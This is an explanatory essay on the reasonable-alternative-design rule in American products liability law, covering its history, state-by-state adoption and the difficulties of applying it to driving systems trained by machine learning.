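# The reasonable-alternative-design requirement in products liability, applied to autonomous vehicles and AI

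## What must an injured person prove under the reasonable-alternative-design rule?

In American law, products liability lets people hurt by a defective product recover money from the companies that made or sold it. Most of it is state law, and judges built much of it case by case. Under one of its central rules, followed in much of the United States, an injured person (the plaintiff) who claims that a product's design was dangerous must show that the maker could have used a safer, practicable design, called a reasonable alternative design. Scholars and judges have disputed the rule from the start, and states still differ on it. Driving software that learns from data has created new difficulties for it.

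The usual statement of the rule is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998). Restatements summarise American common law, the law that judges make. They are written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. Each short rule comes with official comments, illustrations and notes by the reporters, the scholars who do the drafting. None of this binds a court until that court adopts it. A judge who disagrees with a rule can ignore it, as Toke (1996) points out in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*.

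The reporters for the 1998 volume were two law professors, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski. In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, Twerski and Henderson (2009) explained what they had meant and why they had chosen that wording. Because they were also defending their own work, the article is a better guide to the text's meaning than to its merits.

### Three kinds of defect

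The Restatement makes a seller liable only for harm that a defect caused, and it divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes a unit depart from its intended design, such as a hairline crack in a soda bottle. The seller is liable for this kind of defect even after taking all possible care. A warning defect is the lack of an adequate warning or instruction that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A design defect is a danger built into every unit.

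Design defects are harder to judge than manufacturing defects because the court has no obvious standard for comparison. When a bottle is cracked, a jury can compare it with the sound ones. Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, draws this contrast from a 1984 Minnesota case about a dockboard. Nobody doubted that the board was in the condition its maker intended. The plaintiff was challenging the design itself, so the maker's specifications could hardly serve as the standard.

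Courts have mostly used two other standards. Under the consumer-expectations test, they ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions, gives the example of a bicycle whose brakes do not hold when a rider would reasonably expect them to. Under the risk-utility test, courts ask whether the harm a safer design would have prevented outweighs its added expense and lost usefulness. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court lets plaintiffs use either test. In its version of the risk-utility test, a reasonable person weighs the probability and seriousness of the harm against the burden of taking precautions.

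Section 2(b) is a risk-utility test that requires the injured person to prove a reasonable alternative design. Under comment g, consumer expectations remain relevant evidence, but a product's failure to meet them does not by itself establish a design defect.

### The elements of section 2(b)

Justice Larson (2006), in *Parish v. ICON Health & Fitness, Inc*, a decision of the Iowa Supreme Court, sets out the final wording. In close paraphrase, a product is defective in design when the seller, or someone earlier in the chain of distribution, could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and when the omission of that design "renders the product not reasonably safe". The plaintiff therefore has to prove four things:

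- the product posed a foreseeable risk of harm;
- a reasonable alternative design was available;
- that design would have reduced or avoided the harm;
- without it, the product was not reasonably safe.

An injured person seldom has difficulty proving that a machine's risks were foreseeable. According to comment m, which Steenson quotes from the April 1997 final draft, experts generally know or could know the physical risks of foreseeable uses of a mechanical product. But the dangers of drugs and toxic chemicals may be unknowable when they go on sale, so under the comment the plaintiff must show that the relevant experts knew or should have known of the risk.

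The parties argue more in court about whether a safer design was available at the time of sale. A few courts instead hold makers to what was known by the time of trial, but Twerski and Henderson report that most do not, and that even those few balance risk against utility. Under comment d, a maker may offer evidence that its design was the safest on the market. That evidence may make the plaintiff's task difficult, but it does not settle the case. If an expert persuades the jury that a safer design was practicable at the time of sale, the jury can find a defect even if no manufacturer had adopted that design or considered it for commercial use.

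The plaintiff does not have to build the thing. Under comment f, as FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* summarises it, the alternative must be practical and technologically feasible, but no prototype is necessary. A car case shows what such proof looks like. CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a casebook chapter, reprints *Ford v. Trejo* (2017), in which the roof of a Ford Excursion crushed in a rollover and a passenger died. His widow offered evidence that Ford could have reinforced the roof for $70 in production costs and 70 pounds of weight. Ford disputed that the change was feasible. (The case came from Nevada, whose supreme court refused to make such proof compulsory, but the widow had it anyway.)

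Without such evidence, a claim can end before a jury decides it. The Fifth Circuit (2014), a federal appeals court, upheld judgment for Toyota in a suit over a driver's death in a 2010 Highlander in Texas. The plaintiff blamed the side-curtain airbag, and the design claim failed because he had too little evidence of a safer alternative. Comment d gives an illustration in which a young woman dives into a shallow above-ground pool, her hands slide apart on the slippery vinyl bottom, and she hits her head. However severe her injuries, she has not established a defect, because all the experts agree that the liner was the safest available and that nobody could feasibly have made a less slippery one.

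To decide whether the product was "not reasonably safe" without the alternative, courts weigh a long list of factors from comment f. As *Trejo* recites them, they include:

- the size and probability of the foreseeable risks;
- the warnings and instructions;
- what consumers expected, including what advertising led them to expect;
- the effect of the change on production costs and on how the product works;
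- its effect on durability, maintenance, repair and looks.

The alternative must also make the product safer overall, not only in the accident that hurt the plaintiff. The reporters thought this too obvious to need a citation. They wrote in their notes that if a change would have made the product more dangerous in general, the fact that it would have saved this plaintiff "is of no moment".

Car seats show why. In *Mikolajczyk v. Ford* (2008), an Illinois case that Twerski and Henderson discuss, a drunk driver hit a Ford Escort from behind at high speed. The driver's seat gave way, and its occupant slid backwards and struck his head on the rear seat. His widow blamed the yielding seat. Ford answered that its designers had to plan for frontal, side, rear and rollover crashes with occupants of every size, that the same seat might be safer for other drivers in other collisions, and that it may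 even have spared the passenger in the back of this very car a worse injury. A stiffer seat might have saved one man and still not have been a reasonable alternative. (Illinois declined to adopt section 2(b) itself, though its court borrowed the list of factors.)

### Learned Hand's formula and a worked example

The reasoning behind all this is older than products liability. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide whether someone had been negligent, meaning careless in the legal sense. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

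*B* < *P* × *L*.

Twerski and Henderson say they tried to state the essence of this formula in plain words. The alternative design is the precaution. Its burden is the added cost plus any lost usefulness, which is weighed against the expected harm the design would prevent. They left the words "negligence" and "fault" out of the rule and used them only in the comments, because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability, which means liability without proof of carelessness. They add in a footnote that they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability."

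In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer sells 100,000 vehicles without an extra sensor and expects 10 serious crashes as a result, each costing $5 million. The sensor would prevent eight of those crashes, saving $40 million, but would cause one new $5 million crash by braking when nothing is there. The net saving would be $35 million.

The sensor is a reasonable alternative design if it costs less than $350 per vehicle, the price at which its total cost equals what it saves. At $300 per vehicle, the total cost is $30 million, so the sensor meets the test, but at $400 the total rises to $40 million, which is more than it saves.

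Small changes to the facts can change the result. If false braking also annoys owners, and they would pay $60 a vehicle to avoid it, the burden rises by $6 million. The $300 sensor then costs $36 million in total, more than the $35 million it saves. If instead the sensor cost $400 when the maker sold the vehicles and $300 by the time of trial, the maker wins in most states, because courts there use the price at the time of sale.

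The outcome also depends on which crash injured the plaintiff. Someone hurt in one of the two crashes that the sensor would not have prevented cannot rely on it, whatever its price. Someone whom the sensor would have saved still loses if it cost $400. If the maker does fit the sensor, the person hurt by its false braking cannot simply propose a vehicle without it, because removing it would prevent one crash but allow eight others. He would need to propose a better sensor.

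Real trials seldom involve such exact figures. Under New Jersey's instructions, jurors decide whether the safety benefits of the proposed change were greater than its costs and disadvantages, "including any diminished usefulness or diminished safety." An injured person can still lose if the benefits are only slightly greater. The drafters note that several designs can all be reasonably safe, so a maker's choice is not automatically defective because another was better on balance. A $349 sensor, with benefits that exceed its costs by only a dollar per vehicle, would make a weak case.

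The court compares the vehicle's design with a safer version of the same sort of product, a comparison Twerski and Henderson call marginal. It deliberately does not ask whether the vehicles, as a type, do more good than harm. Twerski and Henderson rejected the approach they call aggregative, which would weigh all the risks of a type of product against all its benefits. That approach leads to category liability, which is liability for selling a whole type of product even though no safer version was possible.

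The standard example of a change that does not count as an alternative design is alcohol-free whisky. Removing the alcohol would protect people who abuse whisky but ruin it for everyone else. A New York court used similar reasoning in 2008 when it refused to treat "light" cigarettes as a safer version of regular ones. On this view, legislatures should decide whether such products may be sold at all.

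The reporters write that American courts have never imposed category liability. Toke, who also opposed it, says courts accepted the idea three times but legislation overrode them each time.

### Ways round the requirement

Some plaintiffs can win without proving an alternative design. The most important route is the malfunction inference in section 3 of the Restatement. It lets a court infer a defect without proof of a specific flaw if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a product defect and, in the particular case, did not result solely from other causes. Twerski and Henderson's example is a car whose steering fails as the owner drives it out of the dealership. Nobody could defend that failure as a sensible trade-off between risk and usefulness, so the court need not weigh the two. The plaintiff need not say whether the fault lay in the design or in that one car.

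Steenson expected courts to read the section narrowly, and cited an older Minnesota case, *Cerepak v. Revlon* (1972). A deodorant bottle broke in a woman's hands as she twisted the cap. She had not mishandled it, but she still had the bottle and called no expert to examine it, and she lost. Minnesota courts had been more lenient when a fizzy-drink bottle exploded, partly because the explosion often destroys the evidence. Steenson concluded that the inference is for people who cannot prove the defect directly.

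Under Section 4, a product that does not comply with an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk that the lawmakers meant to reduce, and the plaintiff does not have to prove a reasonable alternative design. A jury may consider the product's compliance, but compliance does not rule out a defect.

The remaining exception, comment e, covers "manifestly unreasonable" designs, which have so little usefulness and so much danger that a court might impose liability even though no alternative exists. The official illustration is an exploding cigar that sets a man's beard on fire. Whether an alternative exists can depend heavily on how broadly the court describes the product. Suppose a child is injured by a toy gun that fires hard pellets. If the court describes the product as a toy gun, one that shoots water or ping-pong balls is a reasonable alternative, and the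 child can rely on section 2(b) without comment e. But if the court describes it as a *realistic* toy gun and treats the hard pellets as essential, there is no alternative, and only comment e could help the child.

The reporters, Twerski and Henderson, did not want this exception, but members of the institute pressed for it. While it was still in draft, Toke urged its removal because he feared it would become broad enough to defeat the rule. Twerski and Henderson say they chose to "bear hug" the idea to make it harmless. They seem to have succeeded, since by their count no court had used comment e to impose category liability in the ten years after publication.

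The plaintiff in *Parish*, the Iowa case, tried to win without an alternative design and lost. In 1999, James Parish attempted a back somersault on his brother's trampoline, landed on his head and lost the use of his arms and legs. He conceded that he had no alternative design to offer, but argued that no backyard trampoline can be safe. Justice Larson replied that some fourteen million people used trampolines, that by the plaintiff's own figures only half of one percent of jumpers had been injured in 2002, and that trampolines ranked below basketball, cycling and football for injuries. He added that they provided exercise, entertainment and therapy for children with cystic fibrosis. The court held that no reasonable jury could put trampolines in the same class as the exploding cigar, and it upheld judgment for the manufacturer without a trial.

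## Why did the rule challenge the consumer-expectations test, and which states follow it?

Section 2(b) replaced a rule that required much less of an injured person and that American courts had taken about a century to reach. Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* recounts that, at first, someone hurt by a product could sue its maker only if the two had a contract. Courts in New York, New Jersey and elsewhere dropped that condition in the twentieth century. Plaintiffs then had to prove negligence, but the maker held most of the evidence.

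In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court proposed a simpler rule that would hold manufacturers responsible whether or not they had been careless. A Coke bottle had exploded in a waitress's hand, and Traynor's colleagues upheld her award by inferring that the bottler had been careless. Traynor agreed with the result but thought the inference was a fiction. He wrote that responsibility should fall wherever it would "most effectively reduce the hazards to life and health", which meant on the manufacturer, because it was better placed to foresee the danger. The court adopted his view in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a woodworking machine.

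The American Law Institute followed almost at once with section 402A of its Second Restatement, approved in 1964. Green (2009), in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, points out that the section did not restate existing law, since its drafter, William Prosser, had little to build on beyond old cases about contaminated food and a couple of new decisions. Section 402A made commercial sellers liable for harm caused by a product sold "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer," even if they had taken all possible care. Its comments explained both "defective" and "unreasonably dangerous" by what an ordinary consumer would contemplate. By the late 1980s, 37 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the section, according to a count cited by Toke (1996) in *Restatement (Third) of Torts and Design Defectiveness in American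 Products Liability Law*.

### From exploding bottles to design choices

An exploding bottle is an easy case for such a rule, but design cases are harder because a product can injure people while working exactly as it should. Keating's *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?* gives the examples of knives, which cut, and skis, which slide downhill fast. Few people would want the makers of either product to pay for every injury.

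Scholars disagree about whether section 402A was meant to cover design. George Priest argued in 1989 that it was meant to cover only manufacturing flaws. Green thinks it was meant to address how a product performed, regardless of where the fault arose. A gun that fires when nobody has touched the trigger is defective whether the fault is in its design or its manufacture. Both agree that nobody expected to use the section to decide how much safety a maker should build in. Cars designed like tanks would prevent almost all of the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, but a consumer's expectations are little help in deciding how far makers should go in that direction.

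The consumer-expectations test could also defeat a plaintiff who offered a safer design. In *Halliday v. Sturm, Ruger & Co.* (2002), a three-year-old boy in Maryland found his father's handgun under a mattress, loaded it as he had seen people do on television, and fatally shot himself. The plaintiffs proposed several designs that would have been harder for a small child to fire, but they lost because the gun had worked as any consumer would expect.

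California gave plaintiffs two ways to establish a design defect. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a man injured by a lift loader lost at trial under the consumer-expectations test, and the state's supreme court reversed. It held that a design is defective if it fails that test, or if it caused the injury and the maker cannot prove that its benefits outweigh its risks.

Under this second test, once the plaintiff showed that the design had hurt him, the burden of proof shifted to the maker to justify it, because the technical facts were "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". The plaintiff did not have to offer an alternative design. Jurors were to judge the design using what was known by the time of trial. Keating counts at least eight states whose courts followed *Barker*.

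The consumer-expectations and risk-utility tests can give opposite results. Keating mentions latex gloves that cause disabling allergic reactions in some health workers who wear them. The gloves fail consumers' expectations even if nobody could reasonably have known of the risk when they went on sale. He also describes a sport utility vehicle whose high, narrow wheelbase helps it off-road but makes it more likely to roll over on pavement. It may pass a risk-utility test and still fail the expectations of a driver who thought it was as stable as a sedan.

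In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California court narrowed the consumer-expectations test. A car's front wheel had smashed into the floorboard in a collision, and the court held that people do not know from ordinary experience how a car should perform in such a crash. It reserved the test for failures that jurors can recognise without an expert's opinion of the design, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. Other cases go to *Barker*'s second test. The choice between the tests depends on whether everyday experience is enough to judge the failure. Lawyers often describe *Soule* as a rule about complex products, but a car is complex in both examples.

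It is hard to say when the consumer-expectations test applies. In 1995 a California appeals court let a woman injured by her airbag in a low-speed collision rely on the test, and it held that evidence of how well airbags work was irrelevant. In 1999, on similar facts, an appeals court upheld a ruling that the test did not apply.

### Drafting section 2(b)

Henderson and Twerski began work as reporters for the new Restatement in 1992, two years before *Soule*. By their account, most courts were already weighing risk against utility in design cases while calling the result strict liability. Pointing this out would have seemed "nothing short of heresy" to believers in strict liability, and they feared that many courts would reject the Restatement without a fair hearing. Leaving the word "negligence" out of the rule let courts use whichever label they liked. Toke explains that some courts kept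 the "strict liability" label because they wanted to limit manufacturers' ability to blame careless plaintiffs, or because they thought a negligence standard might be too lenient toward small manufacturers.

The reporters feared that admitting the test was risk-utility would make category liability seem legitimate, and they relied on the alternative-design requirement to prevent that. They therefore resisted even friendly amendments. Harvey Perlman, one of their advisers, wanted the rule to cover any design that posed unreasonable risks, with a comment explaining that an alternative design was the best proof. The reporters refused because a court could then have held a product defective even if nobody knew how to make it safer.

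A first draft went to the institute's annual meeting in May 1994. Objections, mainly from plaintiffs' lawyers and academics, stopped its adoption, and one law professor called the draft "itself demonstrably defective" in a memorandum. Robert Habush, a plaintiffs' lawyer, put two proposals to the meeting. The first, now known as the Habush Amendment, removed the need for an alternative design when a product is so dangerous and so useless that no rational adult who knew the facts would choose to use it. The members approved it, and it became the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, which has an exploding cigar as its example.

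Habush's second proposal would have made manufacturers prove that a safer design was not economically or technologically feasible, but the members voted it down. It would have helped far more people than the first because feasibility, unlike exploding cigars, comes up in most design cases. The institute adopted the design standard unchanged in May 1995.

The reporters, Henderson and Twerski, recalled that members had pressed them into the first change. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, they also defended it as principled and necessary, because judges had so often raised the possibility in passing.

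### The critics' case

Critics disputed the reporters' claim to be describing existing law. In a 1995 article summarised by Keating, Frank Vandall argued that most states did not require an alternative design and that most did not use risk-utility balancing as their only test. He also found the states evenly split over whether to judge manufacturers by what was known at the time of sale or of trial. According to Twerski and Henderson, Marshall Shapo found too little support for the standard in the cases and thought it unfair to demand technical proof from injured people.

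According to Clune, John Vargo, who published a survey of the states in 1996, emphasised that plaintiffs would lose an advantage of strict liability, which had spared them from proving facts that only the maker knew. The Nebraska Supreme Court had made a similar point in 1987, when it abolished its own alternative-design requirement. State law already gave makers a state-of-the-art defence, and the court saw no sense in making plaintiffs rebut it before anyone had raised it.

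Writing in 2024, Keating claims less about the case law but criticizes the institute more harshly. He accepts that a skilled lawyer could have read the cases as leading either to negligence or to what he calls enterprise liability. Under enterprise liability, businesses pay for the injuries their defective products cause, whether or not they were careless, and spread the cost among everyone who benefits. He argues that the institute's only authority comes from the law it restates. He thinks it took a side and presented that choice as a summary, which he calls "a kind of bad faith".

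His charge could hold even if Vandall miscounted, but only if the law was divided in substance, which the reporters deny.

### What happens in court

Twerski and Henderson first reply that a design can be unreasonably dangerous only if the maker should have designed the product more safely or if nobody should sell that kind of product at all. Courts refuse to impose liability on the second ground. A court that weighs risk against utility must therefore be comparing the product with a safer alternative, even if it lists that alternative as just one factor among many.

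They also reviewed the reported decisions state by state and found that, except when a product simply malfunctioned, plaintiffs "rarely, if ever" reached a jury without evidence of a feasible alternative. Their best example is Missouri, whose supreme court has refused to have juries instructed on consumer expectations, risk-utility or alternative designs. Jurors there decide only whether the product was unreasonably dangerous. Yet judges applying Missouri law regularly dismiss claims when the plaintiff's expert cannot support a safer design. A man swept into a combine harvester lost because his expert's proposal for a barrier did not meet the federal standard for reliable expert evidence.

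*Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool* (1997) is a weaker counterexample than it seems. The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected the reporters' draft, calling the requirement an undue burden that might keep valid claims from a jury. But the plaintiff's side had proved several alternative designs, and the trial had focused almost entirely on them. The court also held that jurors should weigh risks and benefits when a product is too complex for consumers to have formed expectations. A concurring judge complained that this came "dangerously close" to the requirement the court had rejected.

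Later events in Connecticut support the reporters' position. By 2009 they could find no Connecticut plaintiff who had reached a jury in an ordinary design case without an alternative design. In a 2016 cigarette case, *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds*, the state's supreme court confined the plain consumer-expectations test to obvious failures. Clune concludes that Connecticut will now require an alternative design in almost all other cases.

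*Mikolajczyk*, the 2008 Illinois case about the yielding car seat, supports them less clearly. The court declined to adopt section 2(b) because it did not want to require every plaintiff to plead and prove an alternative design. It held that if either side offers risk-utility evidence, either side may ask the court to instruct the jury to weigh risk against utility, with consumer expectations as one factor. Ford had offered such evidence, and the court ordered a new trial.

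A manufacturer in Illinois can therefore turn almost any consumer-expectations case into a risk-utility case, so a sensible plaintiff will have an alternative design ready. The reporters call the consumer-expectations test "a dead letter" there, which is probably right as a prediction of how lawyers will behave. But Illinois law still differs from section 2(b), because the lack of an alternative weakens a claim without necessarily defeating it. In Iowa it usually defeats the claim, as it did when James Parish sued over his trampoline accident.

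The reporters' survey has a further weakness. Lawyers offer alternative designs partly because jurors want to hear what the maker should have done, so the reported cases seldom show what a court would do with a strong claim that lacked one. And the reporters' own footnotes contain some exceptions:

- In 2007 a Florida appeals court found no evidence of an alternative design for a cigarette and still upheld the plaintiff's verdict, on the consumer-expectations test.
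- A Missouri court upheld a verdict over menthol cigarettes in 2008 without requiring an alternative.
- In 1998 a federal court applying Puerto Rican law upheld a verdict for someone burned by a Toyota airbag, although the company's witnesses had testified that no better design was feasible. The burden was on Toyota, as in *Barker*, and the jury did not have to believe them.

These cases are few, but they are the ones in which the choice of rule decides who wins.

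### Counting the states

In 2009 Twerski and Henderson counted 24 states and the District of Columbia as clearly supporting section 2(b). Clune's 2024 survey lists 16 jurisdictions that use a risk-utility test and require an alternative design, plus North Carolina, which does the same except for firearms. The table groups all 51 jurisdictions according to that survey.

| Rule | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
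| Risk-utility test, alternative design required (17) | Alabama, District of Columbia, Georgia, Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina, Texas, West Virginia, Wisconsin |
| Jury hears the consumer-expectations test, but the plaintiff must prove an alternative (5) | Arkansas, Indiana, North Dakota, Utah, Virginia |
| Risk-utility test without the requirement, or a state formula close to risk-utility (4) | Delaware, Montana, New Hampshire, New Mexico |
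| Both tests available, with variations (7) | Alaska, Hawaii, New York, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Washington |
| Both tests in simple cases, risk-utility in complex ones (4) | Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida |
| Consumer-expectations test alone (7) | Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Vermont |
| Other mixtures (7) | Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, New Jersey, Oregon, Wyoming |

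Only 15 of the reporters' 25 appear in the first row, mainly because the reporters asked what a plaintiff needs in order to reach a jury, while Clune sorts states largely by the test the jury then applies. Arkansas, for example, adopts the consumer-expectations test by statute. But when a lift truck tipped over and its driver lost a leg, a federal appeals court ended his case because he had no reliable evidence that a guard would have worked. Together, the first two rows list 22 jurisdictions that normally require an alternative, close to the reporters' 25.

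Some of the remaining differences come from thin evidence. For Rhode Island, the reporters relied on a 1999 state supreme court opinion that quoted section 2(b), while Clune cites a federal trial court's decision from the following year and classifies the state the opposite way. The reporters' entry for Virginia rests on federal judges' predictions of what the state's courts would do. The law has also changed in both directions since 2009. Wisconsin's legislature replaced the consumer-expectations test with a risk-utility test that requires an alternative design. Pennsylvania, undecided in 2009, chose in 2014 to allow either test.

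The requirement is most secure where a legislature has enacted it, because courts can abandon a Restatement rule but not a statute. In 2009 the reporters listed five such states: Louisiana, Mississippi, New Jersey, North Carolina and Texas. In Louisiana the alternative must have existed when the product left the maker's control. Courts applying Texas law also expect expert evidence on the alternative's cost and any new dangers it would create. One threw out a jury's verdict against a ladder company because the plaintiff's expert had never assessed the risks of his proposed design. In New Jersey a plaintiff usually has to show an alternative, but the maker has a defence if it proves that no practical one existed.

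The Nevada Supreme Court rejected the alternative-design requirement in *Ford v. Trejo* (2017), a crushed-roof case. Ford argued that ordinary consumers have no expectations about a roof's strength-to-weight ratio. The court replied that experts can explain such things and that jurors cope with equally difficult evidence in other kinds of trial. By its count, only eight states used risk-utility as their sole test, a narrower criterion than Clune or the reporters used. Clune agrees with the court about jurors and wants every state to offer the consumer-expectations test alongside risk-utility. But Clune also cites a 2020 survey by Twerski, which found that plaintiffs in states with only the consumer-expectations test almost always offered an alternative design anyway.

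Florida's position is less settled than the table suggests. Its supreme court rejected the risk-utility standard in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). In *Cavanaugh v. Stryker* (2020), an intermediate appeals court adopted a split like California's, which uses risk-utility for complex cases. An intermediate court cannot overrule the state's highest court, although Clune treats *Cavanaugh* as overruling *Aubin*. In a suit over a complex product, the plaintiff can therefore cite *Aubin* for the consumer-expectations test, and the manufacturer will cite *Cavanaugh* for risk-utility.

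## Can a plaintiff show a better design for a driving system that learned from data?

The plaintiff in *Trejo* could point to a roof and say how Ford should have reinforced it. A plaintiff challenging a learned driving system has no such obvious part to point to, because the system's decisions come from a neural network with millions of numerical weights, which engineers set by training it on recorded driving. Abraham and Rabin propose in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* that a compensation fund replace lawsuits over highly automated vehicles, largely because defects in them will be so hard to establish. Rabin predicts in Stanford Lawyer's *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin* that the idea of a reasonable alternative design will become "distinctly unhelpful" as the software learns and keeps revising its own instructions.

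### The argument in five steps

Other scholars have added to this objection. Put together, their points make an argument in five steps:

1. Nobody can locate the flaw in a trained network.
2. The plaintiff therefore cannot name a specific change.
3. Even if she names one, she cannot show that the retrained network would have avoided this crash without causing others.
4. The maker keeps updating the software, so it is unclear which version is "the design".
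5. The experts she needs cost more than most claims are worth.

In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), Marchant and Bazzi describe most machine-learning systems as black boxes whose decisions people usually cannot follow. It may therefore be hard to find the exact flaw behind a crash. In *Automated Driving & Product Liability* (2017), Walker Smith warned that plaintiffs would face technical and financial barriers if courts made them show how and why a system performed badly.

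He illustrates the problem of causation with a minor accident. In February 2016 one of Google's research cars tried to merge in front of a public bus, predicting that the bus would yield. The test driver also expected it to yield and did not intervene, and the vehicles collided. Google then updated its software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield. But the system works with probabilities, so the update only made the car less likely to attempt the same merge. A plaintiff could not be certain that the updated car would have stayed in its lane.

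Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue more broadly in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's independence obscures the causal link between human choices and the harm. That difficulty is greater where liability depends on what somebody knew or intended. Under section 2(b), the plaintiff has to criticise a design but need not trace the car's decision to a particular engineer.

There is some evidence from verdicts that product claims are expensive to bring. Walker Smith examined a decade of American verdicts and found that, in motor-vehicle cases over a death, defendants won 64% of product-liability cases and 38% of ordinary negligence cases. Across injuries of all kinds, the median award to winning plaintiffs was $2 million in the product cases and $30,000 in the negligence cases. He suggests that the cost of a complex product claim discourages people with lesser injuries from pursuing one.

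### What retraining might do to other crashes

An extension of the sensor example, again with invented figures, shows why side effects matter so much. Suppose that instead of fitting the sensor, the maker could retrain the network for $5 million in total, or $50 a vehicle, and prevent the same eight crashes, which would have cost $5 million each.

Retraining adjusts weights that the network uses everywhere, so it can also change how the cars behave in situations that had nothing to do with those eight crashes. Suppose the engineers expect between two and 12 new crashes. If *n* is the number of new crashes, the net benefit in millions of dollars is

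40 − 5 − 5*n* = 35 − 5*n*.

| New crashes | Harm they cause | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 million | Gain of $25 million |
| 7 | $35 million | Zero |
| 12 | $60 million | Loss of $25 million |

The price of retraining hardly matters, because making it free would only raise the break-even point from seven new crashes to eight. Uncertainty about the number of new crashes matters far more. If every number from two to 12 is equally likely, the chance of a net gain is five in 11, or about 45%. A plaintiff would lose because she has to show that the change was more likely than not an improvement.

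The plaintiff cannot narrow the range by road testing either. Marchant and Bazzi cite a RAND estimate that an autonomous vehicle would need at least 275 million miles of test driving to show that it is as safe as a human driver. A fleet of 100 vehicles might take a decade or more to drive that far.

### Alternatives outside the network

A plaintiff can criticise the maker's other design choices instead of the network. The maker also chooses the sensors, the roads where the system will operate, how it checks that a driver is watching, and the manoeuvre it falls back on when something goes wrong. A proposal to keep the system off roads with cross-traffic is as specific as a proposal to reinforce a roof. This reply meets the first two steps, because she can name a change without finding a flaw in the weights.

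Marchant and Bazzi observe that a design includes its specification, what its designers wanted the product to do. A bad specification may show in the vehicle's behaviour, and a plaintiff may spend less proving it than proving that the software fails to meet a good one. Burke Robertson (2024) recommends that courts treat collaborative driving, in which a person and a machine share the task, as one system when they allocate liability. Driver monitoring would then clearly be part of the design.

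The side effects of such changes are also easier to estimate. If the software can't be engaged on a county road, the owner drives instead, and there are ample records of how often people crash on county roads.

Walker Smith goes further, suggesting that if a human would have prevented a driverless car's crash, the plaintiff could offer human and machine together as the alternative design. This proposal is weaker because it is open to the objection to category liability. Marchant and Bazzi expect makers to raise that objection when a plaintiff says that a driver-assistance car should have been driverless, and makers could equally raise it when a plaintiff says that a driverless car should have had a driver. A court that describes the product as a driverless taxi may reject a taxi with a driver as an alternative, just as it would reject alcohol-free whisky as an alternative to whisky. Adding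 sensors does not raise this difficulty, and restricting where the taxi may go raises it only if the restrictions remove most of the taxi's usefulness.

### Rival systems and other versions

Plaintiffs in car cases often prove a defect by comparing the car with another product. In the litigation over unintended acceleration in Toyotas, which Marchant and Bazzi say settled for $1.5 billion, plaintiffs argued that the cars lacked a brake override that other manufacturers had installed. The other product must be of the same general kind and must have had the safety feature when the defendant designed its product. Plaintiffs would therefore usually compare a driverless car with another driverless car from the same period.

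The plaintiff does not have to know why the rival's network performs better, so this approach also avoids the first two steps. She still has to show that the rival system would have avoided her crash and that the defendant could practicably have used a similar one. The second point may be difficult to show if the rival's car has more expensive sensors.

Another version of the defendant's own software makes a closer comparison, since the hardware can be the same. Sellwood (2017), in *The Road to Autonomy*, reports Elon Musk's statement that a later Tesla update would probably have prevented a fatal crash. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a software update or other repair made after an injury to prove that the earlier design was defective, but she may use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the maker disputes that. California's courts do not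 apply their own version of the rule to strict liability claims. The rule exists partly so that companies will not put off repairs for fear of lawsuits, which fits Burke Robertson's recommendation that the law encourage regular software updates.

A better version of the driving system is excellent evidence if it came out before the sale, because the alternative plainly existed and Rule 407 does not exclude it. If it came out between the sale and the crash, Rule 407 still does not apply, but the plaintiff must show that the change was already practicable when the maker sold the car. A court might instead treat the last update as a new sale, which would make the date of that update the relevant one.

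These rules resolve most of the objection about updates. Makers generally release driving software in distinct versions, and a vehicle's records can show which one was running. Rabin's worry would be stronger for a car that retrained itself as it drove.

### Replaying the crash

Engineers can also test an alternative on the crash itself, without having to interpret the weights. They run a changed version of the software on the data that the vehicle's sensors recorded and see what that version would have done.

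Until the new version drives differently from the original, the recording supplies all the input the software needs. After that, the car's position no longer matches the recording, so the engineers need a model of how everyone else would have reacted. The model matters little if the other vehicle was parked, but a great deal if it was a bus approaching from behind.

A replay addresses the first half of the third step, whether the altered network would have avoided this crash. Suppose engineers rerun a collision 100 times with slightly different assumptions, and the altered network avoids it in 80 of the runs. The car might still have crashed with that network, as Walker Smith says of Google's update, but the plaintiff only has to prove that it probably would not have.

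The plaintiff can then run the same software through thousands of other recorded situations to look for new crashes. In the retraining example, if this test showed that retraining would cause no more than five new crashes, the gain would be at least $10 million and she would have her proof.

The plaintiff would have to pay to show a better design. The maker usually holds the recordings and the simulator, so her lawyers must obtain them through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and hire people who can use them. Walker Smith thinks crash data will sometimes make the cause so clear that a jury would have only the damages to decide, and at other times will lead to more argument. He cites a New Jersey case in which a carmaker persuaded the court that its own data recorder was unreliable.

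### The advantage of hindsight

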